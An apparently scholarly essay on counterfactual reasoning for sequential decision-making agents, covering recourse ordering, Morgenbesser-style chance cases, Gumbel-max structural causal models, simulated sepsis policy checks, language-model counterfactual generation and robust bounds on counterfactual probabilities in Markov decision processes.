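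The edited-state definition intervenes on the state, and the changed-action definition on the actions. Strict backtracking would also keep the agent's policy fixed, because the policy is one of the equations that produce the agent's behaviour. If the robot on the grid always goes down from the start, chance could not take it to the delivery point, so "had it been there" has no answer unless the robot starts somewhere else. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that backtracking has no solution when the supposed change is incompatible with the laws. Gajcin's search from earlier states is a compromise that obeys the rules of the environment but lets the agent depart from its policy.

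Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider interventions the right choice for recourse, and backtracking promising for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision. They also cite evidence that people are more likely to backtrack when asked what could have caused the supposed change, but that most don't when asked about its effects. Two users who word a question differently may therefore imagine different alternative worlds.

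### Order and time in loan advice

Researchers who study classifiers met the same problems once they treated counterfactuals as advice. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, point out that changing one feature can change another, so the effort a plan takes depends on the order of its steps. In their artificial loan data, one extra unit of daily work raises income by 4 and lowers health by 0.5. The effort at step k is the change that remains to be made after the effects of the earlier steps:

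$$\Delta_k=a_k-\sum_{l<k}M_{lk}\,\Delta_l$$

Here aₖ is the total change wanted in the feature at step k, and Mₗₖ is the effect on that feature of one unit of change at step l. Suppose the plan is to raise work by 1, income by 4 and health by 3. If every feature has the same weight, the formula gives:

| Order | Effort on work | Effort on income | Effort on health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, work, income | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
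| Work, income, health | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Income, work, health | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

All three orders produce the same final application, so feature distance is the same for all three, but the last takes more than twice the effort of the first. Kanamori and colleagues prefer the first order to the second because longer hours harm health. This smaller advantage is doubtful because their model assumes that later steps don't affect features the applicant has already changed. In practice, an applicant who improves their health first might still lose the half point when they work longer hours.

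These plans specify the order of the steps but not when each one happens. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, consider advice that takes a long time to follow, such as getting a degree. The loan applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 has a score of 14 and needs 20. A degree might add 6 to the applicant's income after three years, which would be enough if nothing else changed. But if the debt grows by 0.5 a year, the final score is 36 − 2 × 9.5 = 17, and the bank refuses again. Asking for new advice then may not help, because that advice would also take time to follow.

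De Toni and colleagues prove that advice calculated for a group of similar people stays optimal if the process behind their features is stationary (has no trend or other systematic change) and the bank's model stays fixed. With a trend, the advice can fail, and for any fixed safety margin, some trend will eventually make it too small. Their method forecasts a range of situations the applicant could be in when the action takes effect, then looks for an action that would work even in the worst of them.

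They tested it on a loan dataset with simulated trends, because banks rarely publish records of people who reapply. At step 50, the methods that ignore time gave valid advice in 78% to 92% of cases, but by step 100 this fell to between 7% and 39%. The forecasting method fell only from 82% to 72%, though its results at step 100 varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. On data about reoffending, it did worse than one of the methods that ignore time, at 78% compared with 87%, because it underestimated the trend.

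A step-by-step search does not by itself produce a temporal distance. Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026), in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, train an agent to explain a classifier by adjusting one feature at a time. The agent receives its main reward at the end, for changing the prediction while altering few features and staying close to the original input. Two runs that make the same adjustments in different orders end with the same input and the same reward.

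### Which distance helps people?

Someone who favors edited states can accept all this and still reject temporal distance as a way to explain a policy. If the wall on the grid were moved without retraining the robot, the temporal distance to the delivery point would change even though the policy stayed the same.

Chess also provides an example in favour of edited states. Gajcin and Dusparic describe SARFA, a method that removes a piece from the board and measures how this affects the expected reward of the agent's move. It rates a piece as more important if removing it affects that move in particular and not all moves alike. No legal move removes a piece and leaves the rest of the board unchanged, but the test can still show whether the agent's choice depended on that piece. The test would not help a player who wants to know how to reach a position where a different move is best.

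The user studies so far cannot show which distance works better for people. In the RACCER study, for example, the two groups' explanations probably differed in validity as well as reachability. A better experiment could use grids with walls, where researchers can choose alternative states that are close in features, close in time, both or neither. Four groups would each see one of these kinds of state, and a fifth would see no explanations. Every state would have to be valid.

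Participants would predict the agent's actions in new situations and work out which moves would lead to a different result. The wording would have to be the same for every group, or be varied as a separate factor, because "had" and "if" may make people think differently. If the effect were as small as RACCER's, the study would need roughly 100 people per group to detect it reliably.

If closeness in features improved people's predictions and closeness in time improved their plans, the right measure of distance would depend on the user's task. If closeness in time improved both, there would be little reason to show people unreachable states. If it improved neither, the effort of searching for reachable states would be hard to justify.

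## Whether the alternative world keeps the same luck

Anyone who changes an action in a recorded episode must also decide whether to resample the chance events or keep the ones that occurred. Resampling gives an interventional probability (0.8 for the delivery robot going up in column 2), while keeping them gives a counterfactual probability (0 for the same move). The changed-action definition keeps the recorded chance events. RACCER, which looks for reachable states, samples new outcomes. The edited-state definition mostly avoids the choice because it covers only the agent's action, not the result.

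### Morgenbesser's coin

Philosophers have argued about this choice since the 1970s, using a case from Sidney Morgenbesser. Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* describes a version in which a machine tosses a coin by firing a photon at two slits. The coin lands heads if the photon enters the left slit and tails if it enters the right. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5, and nothing in the earlier state of the world determines which slit the photon enters. Lucky bets on tails, Susan presses the machine's button, and the coin lands heads. Lucky's bet had no influence on Susan or the machine. The question is whether Lucky would have won by betting on heads.

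Most people immediately say yes, which amounts to keeping the luck the same. Lewis's rules for closeness don't easily produce this answer, because they give little or no weight to particular facts after the moment of change. Giving those facts more weight doesn't help much. A world where the coin lands heads again matches the actual toss, but a world where it lands tails matches the actual result of the bet, since Lucky loses there too.

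The usual repair is to hold fixed whatever the change does not causally affect. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, supports this with the case of a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. The traveller tells the mechanic, "If I had caught that plane I'd be half-way to Paris by now." The mechanic, who has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, replies that the traveller would be dead. The mechanic seems to be right, even though the crash was a chance event that was very improbable before take-off, because it had nothing to do with who was on board.

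Edgington proposes going back to a time when the traveller could still have caught the plane, then finding the chance that the traveller dies, given that they catch it and it crashes. More generally, we condition on any later facts that bear on the result and do not depend on the change. She argues that we need this kind of hindsight in ordinary reasoning. For example, someone surprised to see the traveller alive can infer that the traveller missed the plane, because otherwise they would have died on it.

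Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, replies that the intuition comes from a habit of treating the world as deterministic. In his example, a poker player called Doyle folds with the three and five of clubs, and the next cards are the ace, two and four of clubs. If they came from a shuffled deck, their order was settled before he folded, so he would have won by staying in. In a second version, a truly random device generates the cards after the betting has begun. Folding has no influence on the device, but Phillips says that Doyle can no longer claim he would have won, because fixing all the causes of a random event fixes only its probabilities.

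Loewenstein sets out a short argument that Ahmed gives for the intuition in *Out of the Closet*. If something makes no difference to an event, the event would have happened without it. Lucky's choice of bet made no difference to the toss, so the coin would still have landed heads. Loewenstein accepts the first step only for a deterministic world. In a world with real chance, a different bet means a different course of events, in which the coin can land either way even if no one influenced the toss.

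Edgington pointed out an odd consequence of rejecting the intuition. Suppose your rival wins a random lottery at odds of a million to one. If the luck does not carry over, your rival would almost certainly have lost had you scratched your nose a minute earlier. Phillips accepts this and calls such statements useless but correct.

Goodsell (2021), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, gives another argument against the intuition. In the example, infinitely many coins, all isolated from one another, land heads. If we keep the luck, any one coin would still have landed heads had the others been mixed, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. Adding one coin to a collection doesn't change whether it is mixed, so the others are mixed exactly when the whole collection is. The coin would therefore have landed heads had the whole collection been mixed. The same is true of every coin, so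 all of them would have landed heads in a collection that contains infinitely many tails, which is impossible.

Goodsell concludes that we cannot say how Morgenbesser's coin would have landed. The argument assumes that two suppositions have the same consequences if they are true in the same circumstances. Most theories of counterfactuals accept this, but someone who uses a structural causal model doesn't have to. In such a model, a supposition is an instruction to set particular variables, and setting every coin but one is a different instruction from setting them all.

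### When the action sets off the random event

Loewenstein's own objection matters more for agents. Hardly anyone would insist that the coin would still have landed heads if Lucky had pressed the button instead of Susan. Yet the odds are the same whoever presses it, so the rule of keeping whatever the change does not affect seems to require heads. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett avoids this result by keeping a chance event only if the same chain of causes leads to it. Lucky's bet leaves the chain from Susan's finger to the coin intact, but Lucky's pressing the button replaces it. Loewenstein considers this ad hoc, because nothing in either chain influences which slit the photon enters.

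An agent's action often sets off the random event, as pressing the button does. But much of what an MDP treats as chance is not random at all, only unrecorded. The case for keeping the luck therefore depends on what the randomness in the model stands for:

| What the randomness stands for | Comparable case | Case for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact settled earlier but not recorded, such as how a patient's body handles a drug | The shuffled deck | Strong, and Phillips agrees |
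| A random event that the action cannot influence, such as a gust of wind | Lucky's bet | Disputed, though most people favour it |
| A random event that the action sets off, such as the roll of a die | Lucky pressing the button | Weak |

A structural causal model alone does not distinguish these cases. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* writes the bet as W = B × H, where B is 1 if Lucky bets on heads, H is 1 if the coin lands heads, and W is 1 if Lucky wins. In the actual world, B is 0 and H is 1. H does not depend on B, so changing B to 1 leaves H at 1 and gives W = 1, which means Lucky would have won.

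If we write the photon's path as one noise variable that applies whoever presses the button, the same method also implies that the coin would have landed heads for Lucky. We can avoid this by giving each person's press its own noise variable. Then we can't infer anything about Lucky's toss from the recorded one, and keeping the noise has the same effect as drawing it afresh. Whoever writes the equations therefore has to decide whether different people's presses share the same luck.

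### Advice for next time or an account of this episode

A fresh draw shows how well an action tends to work, which is what someone needs to know when choosing a policy or advising the next patient. Keeping the luck of the recorded episode would mislead them, because Lucky's loss is no reason to bet on heads next time.

Keeping the same luck helps explain one particular episode. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant must show that the injury would not have happened with proper care. The better treatment's general success rate is not enough to show this, because the treatment might not have helped this patient. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*,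 apply similar reasoning to teams of agents. They change one agent's action, replay the episode with the same noise, and use the result to work out which actions caused the outcome and how much responsibility each agent bears. They warn that the choice of causal model can strongly affect these conclusions.

The two kinds of answer must agree on average. Suppose the robot goes right from column 2 on 100 occasions. On about 80 there is no gust, so "up" with the same luck would also have kept it out of the ditch. On the other 20 or so, the gust would have blown it in whichever way it went. The average is 0.8, the same as for a fresh draw. Oberst and Sontag prove that, in general, if we replay every recorded episode with its own luck under a new policy, the average return is the new policy's expected return, so keeping the luck divides this expected return among individual episodes.

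### Infer the noise, change the action, recompute

The calculation has three steps, which Judea Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. We infer the noise from what happened in the episode, replace the action, and then run the equations again with the inferred noise. On the grid, we can infer the gust from the fall. With several possible outcomes, we need an equation that connects the noise to each of them.

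The Gumbel-max model supplies one. Let pⱼ be the probability of outcome j given the current state and action. The outcome is

$$Y=\arg\max_j\,\{\log p_j+g_j\},\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$$

where each uⱼ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Every outcome gets a score, made up of the logarithm of its probability and its own piece of noise, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. Noise of this shape, known as Gumbel noise, makes outcome j win with probability exactly pⱼ. A different action changes the probabilities but leaves the noise alone.

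Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the recorded action and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 under another. The first outcome occurred. One set of noise values that could have produced it is 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under the recorded action | −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.61 |
| Score under the other action | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.61 |

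The first outcome has the highest score under both actions. This holds for any noise values that fit the record, because the first outcome already had the highest score, and changing the action raises that score, lowers the second outcome's and leaves the third's unchanged. The first outcome's counterfactual probability is therefore 1, whereas a fresh draw under the other action would give it a probability of 0.6.

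Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of the observed outcome i under the recorded action, and p′ᵢ its probability under the other action. For any different outcome j, the condition is

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i}\ \ge\ \frac{p'_j}{p_j}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{outcome } j \text{ under the other action}\mid i \text{ observed})=0$$

The result can switch from i to j only if the change of action multiplies j's probability by more than it multiplies i's. In the example, the change multiplies the three outcomes' probabilities by 1.2, 0.67 and 1. The first factor is the largest, so the result cannot switch from the first outcome to another.

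When another outcome occurred, the result is less certain. Different noise values that fit the record now lead to different answers, so we average over all of them. The simplest way is to draw many sets of noise, discard those that would not have produced the recorded outcome, and rerun the equation with the rest. For this example, the probabilities can also be worked out exactly:

| Outcome that occurred | How often it occurs | First, under the other action | Second | Third |
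|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Weighted average | | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The bottom row is the fresh draw again. In the rows above it, the chance of the first outcome under the other action ranges from 0.09 to 1, depending on the record of what happened.

Stability makes a strong claim about individuals. Suppose the first outcome is recovery and the two actions are different drugs, with recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Stability implies that everyone who recovered on the first drug would also have recovered on the second, because the second has a higher recovery rate. But some of those patients might be allergic to the second drug, and the recovery rates do not rule this out. With only two possible outcomes, stability implies what epidemiologists call monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment that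 is better on average is never worse for anyone. Data on outcomes cannot confirm this assumption, since other causal models fit the same probabilities. Tsirtsis and colleagues relied on the Gumbel-max model in their study of therapy records, so their results depend on it too.

### Finding a dangerous policy in simulated sepsis care

Oberst and Sontag wanted to help experts check a new treatment policy before anyone uses it on patients. They built a simple simulator of sepsis with four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three treatments (antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation). A simulated patient goes home when all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more signs are abnormal at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose more likely to fluctuate.

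The researchers generated records of up to 20 steps for each of 1,000 simulated patients. The simulated physician knew everything about the patient and chose the best treatment 95% of the time and a random alternative the other 5%. The researchers then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated an MDP from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on it. They designed the experiment so that this policy would perform worse than the physician.

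Two standard methods of estimating a policy's value from records gave the new policy a higher value than the physician's. When the researchers ran it in the original simulator, it did worse than the physician. Counterfactual replays gave equally optimistic results overall, as expected, because they used the same faulty MDP and keeping the same luck does not change the average.

However, the replays showed which patients accounted for the optimistic estimate. For each patient, the researchers generated five counterfactual episodes under the new policy and compared the most common ending with the real one. In 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. A doctor could check these claims against the patients' notes.

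In the case examined, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays ended with the patient going home. The MDP contained no information about glucose. In most of the records, patients whose other three signs were normal went home once treatment stopped, so the MDP gave a high probability of going home to all such patients, including those with low glucose. A doctor who could see the glucose readings would notice the danger.

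The replays were therefore useful even though their predictions were wrong. They produced a short list of cases for an expert to review, and the researchers could see the flaw when they compared one of those cases with information the model lacked. This was only a demonstration, because the researchers had planted the flaw and knew where to look, and no clinicians reviewed the cases. They also didn't test whether ordinary simulations with fresh luck, started from the same patients, would have exposed the flaw just as well. Oberst and Sontag say that the method needs a causal model, that the Gumbel-max model may be realistic in some settings, and that researchers should examine how much the replays depend on it.

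### Why restoring the random seed is not enough

A simulator's random numbers come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. Restoring the seed and changing one action may not replay the episode with the same chance events, because the program uses the numbers in order. If the new action uses more or fewer of them than the original did, later events get different numbers.

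Suppose the delivery robot's simulator checks for a gust at each step, and a gust blows if the next random number is below 0.2. If the robot reaches the charger, the program also draws a number to decide how much charge it gets:

| Random number | Recorded episode | Rerun with "up" as the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Step 1: no gust | Step 1: no gust |
| 0.10 | Step 2: gust | Step 1: amount of charge |
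| 0.70 | Not used | Step 2: no gust |

The gust at step 2 has disappeared because the charger used the random number that would have produced it, not because going up prevented it. Every later event in the rerun now has the wrong number too. *Common Random Numbers*, from the documentation of the health simulation framework Vivarium, warns that even small changes in how many random numbers a program uses, or in what order, can have this effect.

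Researchers who simulate epidemics need to solve this problem because they compare runs with and without a measure such as a vaccine, and want the measure to be the only difference. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) give each simulated person the same random number for the same decision at the same time in both runs. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) compute each number from a label for the event. With this method, "gust at step 2" gets 0.10 no matter how many random numbers the program has already used.

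Someone still has to write the labels, because software cannot settle whether the robot keeps the same luck. If the label is "gust at step 2", a robot that has gone up meets the same gust. If the label is "gust at step 2 in column 2", the robot gets a new draw because it is now in a different column. The example of Lucky and the button raises the same question.

### Language models and their sampling noise

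A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible token a score, and a sampling program picks one at random, favouring high scores. This source of chance is much better understood than the chance in a patient's body. A developer could in principle record the random numbers the sampling program uses as the model writes.

When only the text remains, the noise has to be inferred. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max model. For each position in a text, they sample noise values under which the recorded token would have had the highest sum of model score and noise. They then alter the model and rerun it with the same noise to estimate what it would have written instead. The Gumbel-max model is an assumption, because other sampling methods can produce the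 same probabilities but would give different counterfactuals.

The researchers used the method to look for side effects of common ways of altering a model. One alteration edited GPT2-XL, a small older model, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. A precise edit should not change unrelated text. To test this, they started 500 texts with the first five words of Wikipedia sentences and compared each original with its counterfactual. For this edit and a similar one about koalas, the texts differed by about 10–15%, less than for any other alteration they tried.

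Ravfogel and colleagues also tried 75 texts that did mention the Louvre and Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome, and other details often changed too. In one, the founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became a pope. They attribute this to small differences in token choice, which accumulate quickly because each token affects all the later ones. Part of the drift may also come from matching the noise by position in the text. If the altered model adds a word, every later word gets noise inferred for a different point in the sentence.

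### When the same token means something else

Language-model agents use text to act, for example by choosing from a menu or operating a website. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping the token noise can give meaningless answers for these agents. In the paper's example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle.

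| Option | With the bear | With the lion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face it | Act cautiously |
| 2 | Hide | Face it |
| 3 | Run away | Act cautiously |

Because the agent chose "2", the inferred noise favours the token "2". With the lion, "2" now means facing it, so reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to face the lion, although the record shows a cautious agent.

Sometimes the noise is not defined. If the old menu had three options and the new one has four, the record contains no information about the noise for the fourth. Pona and colleagues set the missing noise to zero so that they could run the comparison, but this choice is arbitrary.

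Their alternative is to carry over a description of the action instead of its tokens. In the example, the description is whether the action is cautious or courageous. They infer the noise behind the description, use it to find the likely description in the new situation, and then choose among the actions that fit. If y′ is the new description, s′ the new situation and a′ a possible action, the probability of a′ is

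$$P(a'\mid y',s')=\frac{P(y'\mid s',a')\,P(a'\mid s')}{P(y'\mid s')}$$

Suppose the model's probabilities for the three options with the lion are normally 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the new description is certain to be "cautious", option 2 is ruled out and the probabilities of options 1 and 3 scale up to 0.6 and 0.4. The method needs only samples of the model's output, not its internal scores.

Pona and colleagues tested it on short biographies written by GPT2-XL, after altering the model so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases under the token method, and in 4% when they used professions as the description. They also tested two small models on Reddit comments, changing the last word of the prompt and using emotions as the description. The most likely emotion changed in 2% and 5% of cases, compared with 32% and 37% under the token method. When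 another language model made up the categories, the rates were higher, at 27% and 41%, but still below the token method's 54% and 67%.

These results show that the method preserves the chosen category, as designed, but not that it correctly predicts what the model would have written. If the altered model tends to give women different jobs from men, keeping the profession the same can hide an effect that an investigator would want to find. The choice of description matters just as much in the game. Hiding from a bear could show caution or a preference for staying still, and these might lead to different choices with the lion.

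### The outside world has luck of its own

The agent's noise is only half of the problem. Pona and colleagues write the agent and its environment as two equations:

$$A_t=f_A(S_t,U^A_t),\qquad S_{t+1}=f_S(S_t,A_t,U^S_t)$$

The first noise variable affects the agent's choice of action, and the second affects the world's response. In the text games, the same choice in the same scene always has the same result, so the second variable has no effect. When a real agent sends an email or searches for a flight, its sampling noise contains no information about how the recipient would have answered a different email or what another website would have charged. Inferring the second variable would require a causal model of those people and systems, which is usually unavailable.

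Researchers can avoid needing such a model by rerunning the agent from the step in question, with and without the changed action, as *ReplayRCA* does. If the agent and the environment make new random choices in both runs, repeating the comparison shows whether the change tends to help from that step onwards. It cannot show whether the change would have made the failed run succeed, because the reruns do not reproduce that run's random choices.

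## Whether data can settle what would have happened

Suppose a very large randomised trial has established that treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 70%. A patient received A and was not cured. The trial cannot settle whether B would have cured this patient, because each participant took only one treatment. It shows what share of patients each treatment cures, but not how many of the patients cured by A would also have been cured by B.

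### Two treatments and one patient

We can sort patients into four types by how they would respond. Many different mixtures of these types fit the trial, including these three:

| Patients whom | Least overlap | Independence | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| both treatments would cure | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| only A would cure | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| only B would cure | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| neither would cure | 0% | 15% | 30% |
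| Chance that B would have cured this patient | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In every column, A cures 50% of patients and B cures 70%. The patient belongs to one of the two types that A fails to cure, which together make up half of all patients, so the chance that B would have worked is the "only B" share divided by 50%. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) proves that the limits of 0.4 and 1.0 cannot be narrowed without further assumptions or another kind of data.

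The answer is 0.4 under monotonicity, the assumption here that B would cure everyone whom A cures. This sets the "only A" share to zero, and the two cure rates then determine the other three shares. Under independence, which is also an assumption, A's failure is no evidence about whether B would have worked, so the answer is the same as for a new patient.

With two outcomes, the Gumbel-max model implies monotonicity, so it gives 0.4. A doctor who sees only 0.4 cannot tell that 1.0 fits the trial data equally well.

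The delivery robot's fall raises the same problem. If one gust affects every possible move, the robot would have had no chance of avoiding the ditch by going up. If each move has its own gust, the chance would have been 0.8. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.44, because it draws new noise for the top-row cell, which the robot could not have reached by going right. All three models are consistent with the transition probabilities, which allow any answer from 0 to 1.

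### More than two outcomes

With more outcomes, even assumptions like monotonicity can leave the answer open. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to generate these outcomes is to lay the four probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, pick a random point, and take the outcome whose segment contains it. If outcome 2 occurred, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. To find what would have happened under the other action, we keep the same point and lay out that action's probabilities. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point falls in the segment for outcome 3. If we use the order 1, 2, 4, 3 for both actions, the point is still between 0.25 and 0.5, but under the other action it falls in the segment for outcome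 4. Both versions reproduce the table exactly, so no amount of data on the two actions could distinguish them.

Counterfactual stability, a condition that the Gumbel-max model satisfies, rules out outcome 3 because the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. But stability does not determine whether the result would have stayed at 2 or switched to 4. The Gumbel-max model gives a 77% chance of staying at 2 and a 23% chance of switching to 4, and this split comes from the shape of its noise distribution.

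Other assumptions may not help much. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) extends monotonicity to more than two treatments and outcomes, but in some of its numerical experiments, several versions of the assumption did not tighten the bounds.

### Bounds over all compatible models

We can calculate the lowest and highest answers given by any causal model compatible with the data, instead of choosing one model. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, show that models with a finite number of noise values are enough for this. In an MDP, each noise value stands for a list that gives the next state for every combination of state and action, and a causal model assigns a probability to each list. A computer can search for the lowest and highest counterfactual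 probabilities among the assignments that reproduce the transition probabilities. This is difficult because the number of lists is so large. A grid with 16 cells and four actions has 16⁶⁴ lists, or about 10⁷⁷.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for an MDP this search reduces to short formulas. Let p be the ordinary probability of the recorded transition and q the ordinary probability of the alternative result. For a different state or action, and with no further assumptions,

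$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{p+q-1}{p}\Big\}\ \le\ \text{counterfactual probability}\ \le\ \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{q}{p}\Big\}$$

The probability that two events with probabilities p and q both occur is at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. If p is the probability of the recorded transition, dividing both bounds by p gives the bounds for cases in which that transition occurred. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, these are 0.4 and 1.0, as in the treatment example.

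The bounds tend to be widest after unlikely events, such as the rare accidents that people often most want explained. If p and q are both 0.9, the bounds are 0.89 and 1, so the record is informative. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the record rules nothing out.

Wide bounds at each step can make the bounds for a whole episode useless, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. One is stability. The other, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, has two parts:

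- The result that occurred cannot be less likely in the alternative world than it ordinarily would be.
- A result that could have occurred but did not cannot be more likely there than it ordinarily would be.

In an example from Lally and colleagues, an agent in state 0 can move to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moves to state 1. They ask where it would have gone if it had started in state 1, which ordinarily leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Without assumptions, each counterfactual probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and their version of stability does not narrow this range. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2. Counterfactual monotonicity gives 0.4 and 0.6, because neither probability may rise above its ordinary value and the two must add up to 1. Lally and colleagues consider this more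 sensible, because the observed move gives no reason to favour either state.

The assumption is less convincing in medicine. Suppose some patients have an infection that resists A but that B clears easily. A's failure is then evidence that B would work, so B's chance of success should rise above its ordinary 0.7. Counterfactual monotonicity rules this out because A could have cured the patient and did not. With both assumptions, the formulas give a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for B's chance of success. They give a range rather than exactly 0.4 because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the transition that occurred, not to what would have followed if A had worked. They say users can drop either assumption where an expert thinks it doesn't apply.

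### Planning for the worst case

Lally and colleagues use the bounds to choose actions. They find the lowest expected return that the bounds allow for each action, then choose the action with the highest of these returns. For example, an action that earns 10 points with a probability between 0.4 and 1 is worth 4 points in the worst case, so a certain 5 points is better. If assuming independence gave a probability of 0.7, the same action would be worth 7 points and would be the better choice.

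They compared the resulting policies with Gumbel-max policies on five tasks. Two were versions of GridWorld, where an agent crosses a four-by-four board to a goal and must avoid a dangerous cell near the centre. Its moves work as intended 90% of the time in one version and 40% in the other. The remaining tasks were a sepsis simulator, Frozen Lake, and a game about avoiding another aircraft. The worst-case values are averages over 100 recorded episodes:

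| Task | Average width of bounds, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 90% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, 40% | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy was bound to score better in this comparison, because it maximises the quantity in the last two columns. The size of the gap is more informative, because it shows that an alternative treatment plan in the sepsis task can look good under the Gumbel-max model but turn out badly under another model that fits the same transition probabilities.

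The comparison also assumes counterfactual monotonicity, which the Gumbel-max model can violate, as in the three-state example. The set of possible worlds used to test the Gumbel-max policy may therefore exclude the one it was designed for. When the researchers dropped both assumptions, the robust policies' worst-case values fell only slightly in most tasks and stayed above those in the last column.

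Robust policies do not always do better on average. For one sepsis episode that ended in death, the Gumbel-max policy had a higher average reward than the robust policy across a sample of compatible worlds, though neither reliably improved on the recorded episode.

Planning for the worst case also favours repeating what happened, because the result of an action is certain only if it is the one recorded in that state. In the less predictable GridWorld, the robust policy made no changes to an episode that had narrowly avoided disaster. This means that no change was guaranteed to help, though one might still have done so.

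### When the transition probabilities are estimates

The method described so far requires exact transition probabilities. In October 2026, Lally and colleagues extended it to probabilities estimated from recorded episodes. They calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability, wide enough that the intervals contain all the true values at once with 90% confidence. Then they find the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities over every set of transition probabilities inside the intervals and every compatible causal model. The resulting bounds also hold with 90% confidence.

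In the treatment example, suppose a smaller trial shows only that A fails in 45% to 55% of cases and that B cures 65% to 75%. With no further assumptions, the lower bound comes from the lowest value of each, (0.45 + 0.65 − 1)/0.45, or about 0.22. The upper bound is still 1, so the range widens from 0.4–1.0 to 0.22–1.0.

The method was tested in the more predictable GridWorld on 100 episodes recorded under a poor policy. For each episode, it calculated bounds on the return that the best policy would have earned. The average counterfactual return should equal the best policy's expected return, 333.

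| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 episodes | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 episodes | 241 | 389 |
| Exact values | 249 | 387 |

More episodes reduce the uncertainty about the transition probabilities but cannot show which causal model is right, so the bounds approach 249 and 387 rather than the single value 333. In the less predictable GridWorld, the bounds are −192 and 102 even when the probabilities are known exactly, and the true value is −40.1.

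These averages also show that the bounds are conservative. The worst cases for individual episodes cannot all be true together, because the average return over many episodes would then be 249 instead of 333. The extended method is conservative for another reason: it bounds each transition separately, so its worst case may combine probabilities that no single causal model could produce.

### The fewest changes that guarantee a target return

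Lally and colleagues use these bounds to find a minimal robust counterfactual intervention, the fewest action changes that reach a target expected return even in the worst case. Let V(s, t, k) be the best guaranteed return from state s at step t with k changes left. Then

$$V(s,t,k)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\min_{P}\sum_x P(x)\,V(x,t+1,k')\Big\}$$

Here P ranges over the probabilities that the bounds allow for the next state x. The number k′ equals k if a is the recorded action and k − 1 otherwise. When k is 0, only the recorded action is available. This is the backwards calculation that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, except that it takes the minimum over P instead of using a single set of counterfactual probabilities.

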